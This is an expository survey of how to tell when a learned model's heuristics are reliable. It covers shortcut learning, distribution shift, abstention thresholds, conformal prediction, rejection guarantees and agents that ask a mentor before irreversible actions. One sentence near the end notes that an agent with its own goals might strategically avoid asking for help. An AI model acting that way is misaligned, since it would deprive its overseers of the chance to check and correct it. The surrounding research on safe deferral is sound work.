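# Recognising when a learned model's heuristics are reliable, and training models to detect those conditions

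## Learned heuristics, environments and reliability signals

During training, an algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples. The model can learn any rule that lowers its error, and many of these rules hold only under the conditions that produced the examples. For instance, a model trained to detect disease on scans from three hospitals may do badly on scans from a fourth. Some researchers try to train such rules out of models. Others accept that models will keep using them, and look for ways to recognise where a given rule can be trusted, so that a model or its operators can decide which answers to act on.

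A *learned heuristic*, or *shortcut*, is a rule that a model learned because it predicted well in training, whether or not the rule is based on what determines the answer. An *environment* is the process that produces a model's inputs and their right answers, such as one hospital, one kind of question or one level of a game. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training environment and the one where people use the model. Inputs are *in-distribution* if they come from the training environment and *out-of-distribution* if they come from a different one.

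### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which a neural network learns to label photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

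Suppose that half the pictures show cows and half show camels, that 95% of the cows stand on grass, and that 95% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that uses only the colour of the ground is right 95% of the time. Of the pictures with grass, 95% show cows, so 0.95 is also the correct confidence in the answer "cow". *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a synthetic version of this task with similar figures (0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 in three environments) and makes the background features a hundred times larger than the animal features.

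On a collection with random backgrounds, where cows and camels are equally likely to stand on either surface, the classifier's accuracy falls to one half. Its confidence stays at 0.95 because it computes confidence from the colour of the ground, and green ground looks the same in both collections. If 95% of the cows stood on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, accuracy would be 5%, and the confidence would still be 0.95.

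Real systems fail in a similar way, if less completely. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a commercial image tagger's output on photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or higher. These labels were correct, so the tagger was not exactly overconfident, but no low score indicated that "cow" was missing from the list.

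Their main experiment used camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild that take a picture when they detect heat or motion. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from other locations in the region, which had the same species in similar proportions. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. Background therefore accounts for much of the drop in accuracy at new locations but not all of it, as might be expected, since the locations also differed in lighting and camera type.

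### Why training does not settle which rule a model learns

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such failures, classifying decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training examples, which is overfitting. Others also work on new examples from the same environment, and a smaller set still works when the environment changes. The paper uses "shortcut" only for rules that work on new examples from the same environment but fail in a different one. This is narrower than the definition above, which does not require the rule to fail.

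In their toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with this layout but no better than guessing once the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Shape was the intended rule, but position and the number of white pixels would also have sorted the training images correctly, so more images of the same kind would not have helped.

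This is why ordinary testing misses the problem. As Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, a held-out test set from the training environment can expose overfitting, but judging a shortcut "depends on all possible unseen data". The evidence has to come from elsewhere, most naturally from a second environment. In the thought experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of the pictures from another. This variation suggests that the link between cow and grass is unstable, but the common practice of pooling and shuffling the data erases it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the whole method assumes the link varies among the training environments. A shortcut that held equally well in all of them could not be detected this way.

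### Why a shortcut can be worth using

It would be easy to conclude that a model should never use a shortcut. The cost of that policy is simple to compute in a small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues. The task is to predict $Y$ from two measurements. One, $X_1$, is a cause of $Y$, and the other, $X_2$, is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

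A predictor that uses $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment. The best predictor that uses both $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives them weights of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which differ between environments because $\sigma^2$ does. When $\sigma^2 = 10$, the mean squared error with both is $10/11$, or about 0.91, and ignoring the "spurious" measurement $X_2$ raises it elevenfold to 10.

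If a fault in the instrument then fixes $X_2$ at one million, the two-variable predictor misses by roughly 900,000, while the predictor that uses $X_1$ alone is unaffected. Arjovsky and colleagues propose discarding $X_2$ because they judge a predictor by its worst environment. Someone who could tell when the instrument had failed would prefer to keep both predictors and switch between them. Recognising the environment would reduce the error from 10 to 0.91 for as long as the instrument works.

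Tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) classes this correlation as spurious, because neither causes the other, but also as predictive and useful. Whether a cue is legitimate can also depend on the task. In a widely used test problem, models have to sort pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds, and they tend to rely on the background. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, observe that the background is irrelevant for classifying the bird by its body but is exactly the right feature for classifying it by habitat.

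They also separate correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data was collected. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of the dataset. This difference affects how widely a heuristic is likely to work. The water cue would probably help with most photographs of wild birds, while the signature would probably stop helping with pictures from anyone else.

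A shortcut may help or mislead, and nobody can be sure beforehand which it will do, so it is sensible to rely on one only where it works. The horse detector that Dagaev and colleagues describe relies on green grass, so it works in Spain but fails in snow-covered Siberia. There is no reason to stop using it in Spain. Some training methods deliberately exploit shortcuts where they hold. Using shortcuts selectively requires a signal, available at the time of use, of whether the shortcut holds in the current environment.

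### What is known about human intuition

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying how firefighters and nurses get it right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

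A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse normally meets both conditions, a regular environment and practice in it. A stock-picker lacks the regular environment, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would predict it. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding are in a regular environment, since physics determines how the steel behaves, but they have had no practice in it. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where skill improves the odds without guaranteeing any hand. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and he checked them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands. His hunches came true because he was infecting the patients.

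Feeling confident in a judgment is a poor guide to whether it is right. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, yet he still felt confident about each new candidate. According to Kahneman and Klein, "no subjective marker" distinguishes correct intuitions from faulty ones, and confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. Experts can be skilled at noticing that a situation is unusual, but they are much worse at telling which of their own hunches are right. Kahneman and Klein therefore consider it safer to check the environment and the judge's history of learning it, both of which an outsider can examine.

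The two conditions apply to trained models with little change. A model needs a stable link between cue and answer, and enough examples with correct answers to learn it. The physician's error also has a rough counterpart. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Training rewarded this. Like most professionals, who are expert in only some of their tasks, a model may be reliable on only some kinds of case, and a single accuracy figure can hide large differences between them.

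The finding about confidence applies less directly to models because it concerns introspection. A model's confidence is a number that anyone can compare with the truth on thousands of cases. Researchers can also measure the internal states behind that number, which nobody can do for a nurse's hunch, and they can train a model to report better confidence. The human result is therefore a reason for suspicion but not evidence about machines. Kahneman and Klein's more encouraging examples are weather forecasters and engineers, who tend to decline questions outside their competence and who work in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error. A model faces no such consequences unless training supplies them. That training takes place in a particular environment, so the resulting confidence signal is another learned rule that is reliable only under certain conditions.

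### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and changed environments

A *reliability signal* is any number or report meant to express how likely a model is to be right, on one input or in a whole environment. The standard untrained signal for a classifier is the *maximum softmax probability*, or MSP. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the MSP is the probability assigned to the top answer. When a language model generates text, the corresponding score is the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of words. A third option is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an output. Here, the property is whether the model's answer is correct.

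A reliability signal might indicate whether an input is unfamiliar, whether an answer is likely to be wrong, or whether the whole environment has changed. Researchers have often used one score for more than one of these purposes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for detecting both errors and out-of-distribution inputs, and found that it tends to be higher for correct answers than for either. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats detecting errors, new classes and out-of-distribution inputs as separate tasks, each with its own line of methods.

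A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. The classifier of Beery and colleagues correctly labelled 59% of pictures from new camera-trap locations, though none of their backgrounds had appeared in its training data. It mislabelled 19% of pictures from the locations it was trained on. A familiar scene can even cause an error, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network may caption an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), a study of mistakes on a standard collection of photographs, a model labelled a picture of a ski mask in front of the Alps "ski", though it contained no skis. The study attributes up to 15% of the errors that leading models of the time made on man-made objects to co-occurrences like this one.

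A change of environment is a change in a whole collection of inputs, and it may not be visible in any single one. In the original collection, one cow in twenty stood on sand, so a single picture of a cow on sand could come from either that collection or the one with random backgrounds. Half the pictures in each collection have green ground. A monitor that recorded only the colour of the ground would show no difference even after a million pictures, although accuracy had fallen from 95% to 50%. Detecting the change requires either some correct answers for the new collection or a second system that recognises the animals.

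*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors rely on signals that don't reliably show whether an input comes from a different distribution. These detectors use a classifier trained only on in-distribution data, and measure whether the input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction. Some of the resulting errors are irreducible, because the classifier had no reason to learn the features that would distinguish the two distributions.

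An environment can also change without making a model perform worse. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as those between hospitals, cameras or countries. They left out several candidates, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and the rating of Yelp reviews across users and years, because the change caused no appreciable drop in performance. A detector that flagged every change of environment would have raised false alarms in those cases. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and unfamiliarity and change are at best indirect evidence of that.

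### Answering only some of the time

A model that has a reliability signal can decline some cases. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act, and *deferral* means handing the case to a person or another system. *Selective prediction* means answering only when the reliability signal passes a threshold. Under this policy, *coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those cases.

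Suppose that a model gives 100 answers and 80 are right, so the risk is 20% at full coverage. A threshold then makes the model abstain on the 20 cases with the lowest scores, 12 of which it would have got wrong. Of the 80 remaining answers, 8 are wrong, so the risk falls to 10% at 80% coverage. Abstaining on 20 cases at random would have removed about 4 errors and left the risk at about 20%, while a perfect signal would have removed all 20 errors. The threshold also withholds 8 right answers. Whether the lower risk justifies this depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention, and for a model with correct probabilities there is a provably best threshold.

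Selective prediction needs only a signal that ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Discrimination* is how well a signal does this. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration*, a separate property, is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. For example, a calibrated model gets 80% of its answers right when its confidence is 0.8.

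A model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong has an AUROC of 1, and a threshold at 0.85 removes every error. Its calibration is poor, because its answers at 0.8 are never right and those at 0.9 always are. In its home environment, the cow classifier gives every picture a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On random backgrounds its AUROC is still 0.5, and its confidence is 45 points too high.

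The two defects also differ in how easy they are to repair. A modest number of cases with known answers would be enough to show that 0.9 should be replaced with 1 and 0.8 with 0. If the signal is constant, however, relabelling its value cannot distinguish one case from another. The known answers must also come from the environment in which the model will work, or the correction may be wrong there too.

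### Kinds of shift

The inputs can change while the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when pictures start to arrive from a night camera. The mix of groups can also change, so that a model receives familiar kinds of case in new proportions. This matters if it handles some of them badly, and a satellite-image model in Koh and colleagues' collection was right 55% of the time in the Americas but only 33% in Africa. New classes can appear, and if a model can only answer "cow" or "camel", any answer it gives for a llama is wrong. Finally, the link between cue and answer can change, as with the random backgrounds, and a heuristic that relies on the cue is then no longer reliable, even though each input may look ordinary.

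Real shifts often combine several of these types, and how a shift is classified depends on how it is described. If cows on grass and cows on sand count as separate groups, for example, random backgrounds also change the mix of groups. For a reliability signal, the practical difference between the types is how detectable they are. A night picture looks different from a daytime one, but a changed link may be undetectable from anything the model computes, as it is for the classifier that uses only the ground.

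Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a learned signal survives such changes. Proofs give exact conditions under which a signal can or cannot work, but only for idealised problems. In experiments with planted shortcuts, the researcher knows which cue the model could learn and controls when it fails, though the cue is usually simpler than those in natural data. Benchmarks on shifted data can use data from real hospitals and cameras, but they cover only the shifts that someone thought to collect. Measurements inside language models can show that activations carry information about correctness, but not whether the model's behaviour depends on that information. Training experiments show whether rewards improve a signal, and the strength of this evidence depends on how much the test questions differ from the training questions. Experiments with agents test signals where actions have consequences,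 often in small simulated worlds. Deployed systems provide evidence from the conditions that ultimately matter, but the right answer may arrive late or never, and when a system hands a case to a person, what the model would have done may never be checked.

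## What can be proved about knowing where a model is reliable

When a model's probabilities are correct, a short calculation shows which cases it should answer. But probabilities learned in one environment may be wrong in another, and no computation on the training data can rule this out. Every guarantee for a changed environment therefore depends on an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old one.

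### The best threshold for abstaining

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs $c$, a fixed number between 0 and 1. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to input $x$ is right. Answering then has an expected cost of $1-p(x)$, so it is cheaper than abstaining when

$$1-p(x) < c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p(x) > 1-c.$$

The average penalty over all inputs is the average of the expected penalties on each input, so a model minimises it by choosing whichever of answering or abstaining has the lower expected penalty each time. Researchers call this Chow's rule and usually cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who had studied abstention for character recognition in the 1950s. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. With two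 possible answers, the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the model should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

Chow's rule requires the probability of being right in the current environment. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, and the cow classifier, whose confidence is always 0.95, answers for every picture. Its average penalty per picture is 0.05 in its home environment but 0.5 on random backgrounds, five times the penalty for abstaining on everything. Chow's rule is still correct on random backgrounds, but the classifier gives it a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.5.

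### The best score for ranking answers

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best possible reliability signal from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability density of input $x$ among the inputs that the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those it gets wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

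$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

Accepting the inputs with the highest $s(x)$ lets through the fewest wrong answers of any selector that discards the same share of right answers. It also gives the lowest risk at any given coverage. Any score that ranks the inputs in the same order does equally well.

Bayes' rule connects this result to Chow's. If $\pi$ is the classifier's overall accuracy, then

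$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by the probability of being right. Chow's threshold becomes $s(x) > \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. With $c = 0.2$ and an accuracy of 80%, the threshold is 1. Suppose that accuracy then falls to 50% because the difficult cases have become more common, while the right and the wrong cases each look the same as before. The old ranking is still the best one, but the threshold should rise from 1 to 4. A modest number of labelled cases would reveal the new accuracy, so this is a mild shift. In a worse one, the densities themselves change, and inputs that used to be safe become risky.

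Heng and Soh also prove that the MSP is an optimal score if, for every input, it equals the probability that the answer is right. This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires the score to match average accuracy among inputs that receive the same score. Even the cow classifier's constant score is calibrated in that sense on data like its training data.

In practice nobody knows $p_c$ and $p_w$. Heng and Soh estimate them by sorting labelled training examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and comparing how close a new input is to each group in the network's feature space. They tested this with a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, on ordinary photographs and six shifted collections, such as sketches, and measured the average risk over all levels of coverage. Comparing distances to the two groups, instead of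 measuring one distance to all the training data, lowered this average from 11.3% to 6.5% with one kind of distance and from 9.8% to 5.9% with another. The MSP's average risk was 8.4%. On product reviews, the MSP alone did slightly better than either of the two-group distance scores.

These results are encouraging, but the lemma does not explain why the estimates should still work under a shift. The optimal ratio is defined for whatever mixture of inputs the classifier receives, whereas the estimate comes from examples in the training environment. The tests also mixed shifted images with ordinary ones, so they do not show how well the ranking works on shifted images alone.

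### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on tables that held only mugs and ingredients. The robot is then used at a table with a vase on it. Its training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

The example can be turned into a proof. Imagine two kitchens in which the robot had exactly the same training and now faces exactly the same table. In the rubbish kitchen, the owner wants the vase swept into the bin. In the heirloom kitchen, the owner wants it left alone. Let the robot abstain with probability $a$, sweep the vase away with probability $b$, and work around it with probability $1-a-b$. These probabilities are the same in both kitchens, because everything the robot could base them on is the same. Its chance of an error is $1-a-b$ in the rubbish kitchen and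 $b$ in the heirloom kitchen. The two add up to $1-a$, so in at least one of the kitchens

$$\Pr[\text{error}] \ge \frac{1-a}{2}.$$

A robot that never abstains is wrong at least half the time in one of the two kitchens. Only a robot that always abstains avoids errors in both, but it never makes coffee. The same argument applies to reliability signals. If the robot reports 90% confidence that sweeping is right, it reports this in both kitchens, and the report is badly wrong in the heirloom kitchen. A larger network or a better training algorithm would not change this.

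A person would probably leave the vase alone, but only because people have learned elsewhere that vases tend to matter to their owners. That knowledge is extra data, and a robot could have it too. Plaut accepts that adding vases to the training data would solve this particular case, but argues that nobody can include every object a robot will meet, particularly since the world keeps changing after training ends.

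The robot could notice that a vase is unfamiliar, because its training tables had none. If the table is clear as usual but a new owner wants tea, the input looks entirely familiar, and no detector of unfamiliar inputs could help. To be safe against that change, a robot would have to abstain on every table, including those in its training kitchen. Most of the theorems below therefore assume that the right answer to a given input stays the same. Some methods use other assumptions. Stable Feature Boosting, for example, can adjust a shortcut to a new environment without labels if the shortcut and the stable cue are independent among inputs with the same right answer.

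### Rejecting inputs from an arbitrary environment

If right answers do not change, a learner can get surprisingly far with inputs from an arbitrary new environment. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the learner labelled examples from the training environment $P$ and unlabelled inputs from the new environment $Q$. The learner outputs a classifier and a region of inputs on which to use it, and abstains everywhere else. The guarantee is that

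$$\Pr\big[\,\mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{err}_Q \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{rej}_P$ is the probability of rejecting an input from the training environment, and $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is the probability that an input from the new environment is accepted but misclassified. The tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, given enough data.

The guarantee requires that the same rule determines the right answers in both environments, and that this rule belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight-line boundaries in a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

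A small example shows why the unlabelled test inputs matter. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the right answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. If every training example is a "no", the interval must lie in one of the gaps between them, but it could be any gap. A learner that had to be safe against every possible test input would have to reject all the gaps. A learner that sees the test inputs can reject only the gaps that contain more than $k$ of them and answer "no" everywhere else. It makes at most $k$ errors, because the true interval lies in a single gap.

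Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea. It first trains a classifier $h$ as usual, then searches the class for another rule that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees on many of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and searches again. When no such rule is left, $h$ must be nearly always right on the remaining test inputs. This is because the true rule is in the class and agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so the search would have found it if $h$ were still making many errors.

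Rejectron would handle a version of the cow problem well. Suppose every cow in training stood on grass and every camel on sand, and $h$ learned to use the ground. The rule "look at the animal" would agree with $h$ on all the training data but disagree on half the test pictures if their backgrounds were random. Rejectron would reject the cows on sand and the camels on grass, and correctly answer the other half, where the shortcut works. It would not have to identify which rule was the shortcut, but its class of rules would have to include one that recognises the animals.

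The guarantee is weaker than it may look, because it does not limit how many of the new inputs the learner rejects. The bound is

$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \le \mathrm{rej}_P + |P-Q|_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where the last term, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any set of inputs. When the environments have no inputs in common, it equals 1 and the learner may reject everything. The error term also counts errors as a share of all inputs, not of those answered. If the learner answers 2% of the new inputs and $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is 1%, half of the answers it gives are wrong.

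This guarantee also requires more data than ordinary learning. With $n$ training examples and a VC dimension of $d$, ordinary learning reaches an error of about $d/n$, while the bound here is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 1% takes 100 examples per unit of VC dimension in ordinary learning and 10,000 here. If even the best rule in the class has an error rate of $\eta$ in both environments, errors and rejections together cannot in general be pushed below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is around 10% when $\eta$ is 1%.

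The learner also needs a batch of new inputs before it decides what to reject. This suits a system that checks a day's uploaded images overnight better than one that must respond at once. Without such a batch, one can certify a threshold on artificial shifts, but the certificate then depends on how closely they resemble the real shift. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejection can be unfair. If a face classifier had few dark-skinned people in its training data, rejecting its unreliable cases would mainly deny service to those people, and collecting better data would be preferable.

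### Rejecting a whole environment

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner labelled examples from the training environment and unlabelled inputs from the new one. The learner tests the two samples, then either rejects the whole new environment or accepts it and outputs a classifier for all of it. With high probability, any classifier it outputs must have low error in the new environment. The learner must also accept with high probability whenever the inputs in the two environments have the same distribution. Without this requirement, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting.

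Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best rule in the class for any set of labels, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Partly for this reason, Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several standard classes, including halfspaces (rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary) and decision trees. To get this efficiency, they assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, but they assume nothing comparable about the new inputs.

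The two approaches suit different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to buy an existing model may prefer a single verdict on all its scans. But if only 2% of the scans are unusual, rejecting those would be more useful than rejecting them all.

A learner can also meet the definition while raising many false alarms. It must accept when the inputs have not changed, but it may reject an environment where they have changed harmlessly, as in the shifts that Koh and colleagues left out of their collection because accuracy barely fell. Since the test uses only unlabelled inputs from the new environment, it would accept the kitchen where the table looks the same but the owner wants tea.

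### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any model, even one whose probabilities are poor, and produces a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that the model did not train on. Each case gets a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. For a target probability of $1-\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, which is the 90th smallest when $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The set for a new input contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

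The proof is a counting argument. It requires the new case and the calibration cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. Whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets are larger. As Heng and Soh note, conformal methods could be adapted for abstention, for example by having the system answer only when the set has one member. However, the 90% applies to all inputs together and may not hold among those the system answers.

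A change of environment breaks exchangeability. If the 99 calibration pictures come from the cow classifier's home environment, about 94 score 0.05 and 5 score 0.95. The cut-off is then 0.05, so every set contains exactly one animal. On random backgrounds, only half of these sets contain the right animal, far below the 90% guaranteed under exchangeability.

A weighted version of the method restores the guarantee when the distribution of inputs has changed but the right answer for each input has not. It weights each calibration case by how common its input is in the new environment relative to the calibration environment, so this ratio must be known. Inputs that never occur in the calibration environment have no usable ratio, so the method cannot cover pictures taken at night if all the calibration pictures were taken by day.

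With random backgrounds, cows on sand make up 25% of pictures instead of 2.5%, and cows on grass are about half as common as before. After weighting, the classifier's errors make up about half of the calibration set, the cut-off rises to 0.95, and every prediction set becomes "cow or camel". The guarantee holds again, but the sets are useless because they never distinguish the two animals. Working out the weights would also require telling cows from camels, which is the classifier's own task. Weighting by the colour of the ground would not help, because half the pictures are green in both environments.

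### When an error cannot be undone

The guarantees so far concern single predictions. An *agent* takes a series of actions, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. Theorists measure an agent by its *regret*, the total reward a reference policy would have earned minus the total the agent earned. If regret is *sublinear* in the number of steps $T$, the average regret per step approaches zero as $T$ grows.

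Most learning algorithms with such guarantees try every action and see what happens. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows the limits of this approach with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to 0 forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess loses $T-1$ in total reward. The two versions of the problem are like the two kitchens, except that the agent does find out which one it is in, after it is too late to change its choice.

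Many theories avoid the problem by assuming that someone resets the agent from time to time, or that it can always return to any earlier state. Others compare the agent's performance only with what it could still achieve after its mistakes. An agent in Hell is optimal by that standard, because all its actions there are equally bad.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask for help does not have to learn by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can query a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. It should also become self-sufficient, so the number of queries must be sublinear in the number of time steps $T$.

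Having a mentor is not enough if the agent rarely asks for help. In the worst case, such an agent is almost bound to cause a catastrophe, even if it knows all the inputs in advance. The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections and picks the safe action in each section independently. There are more sections than queries, so the agent has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but the agent makes many of them. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and an average added risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong action, the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then around $e^{-11}$, or 1 in 60,000, whereas the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

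The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension suffices when the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. The positive result also needs *local generalisation*, the assumption that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations:

$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s' \rVert.$$

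Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in situation $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. Using the mentor's action from another situation $s'$ can therefore add at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$ to the risk of catastrophe.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. On each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent measures the distance from its current state to the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If the distance exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor shows, and stores the state. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps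 improving. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be.

With this algorithm, both regret and the number of queries grow in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from other factors, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Since the exponent is below 1, the agent ends up performing nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first such proof for an unbounded environment with irreversible errors. Earlier proofs assumed a finite number of states, so that an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

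Improvement is very slow unless $n$ is tiny. Ignoring the other factors, after a million steps the agent asks on about 3% of them if $n = 1$ and on about 53% if $n = 10$. With ten dimensions, the agent would need $10^{44}$ steps for the share to fall to 1%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could considerably reduce the number of queries, since their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking.

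Regret here is measured relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would break the vase, the agent can break it too without incurring regret. The theorem also applies only to an agent that follows the algorithm. Plaut concedes in his research agenda that an agent with its own goals might strategically avoid asking for help. He presents asking for help as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent after deployment.

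### Exploring cautiously without a mentor

If no mentor is available, the agent needs another safe option. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has already learned a policy and must decide whether to commit to it or abstain on each input. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees the result only if it commits. The paper measures an input's familiarity by its distance from a central point where the policy is known to earn a positive reward. As inputs move away from that point, the reward can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

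Caution is necessary in this setting because an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. But caution is not always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$, and the policy either earns 1 everywhere or gets steadily worse with distance. The agent can only find out which is true by committing. A single commitment adds about $LT$ to the regret if the policy is bad, and never committing adds $T$ if it is good, so sublinear regret is impossible.

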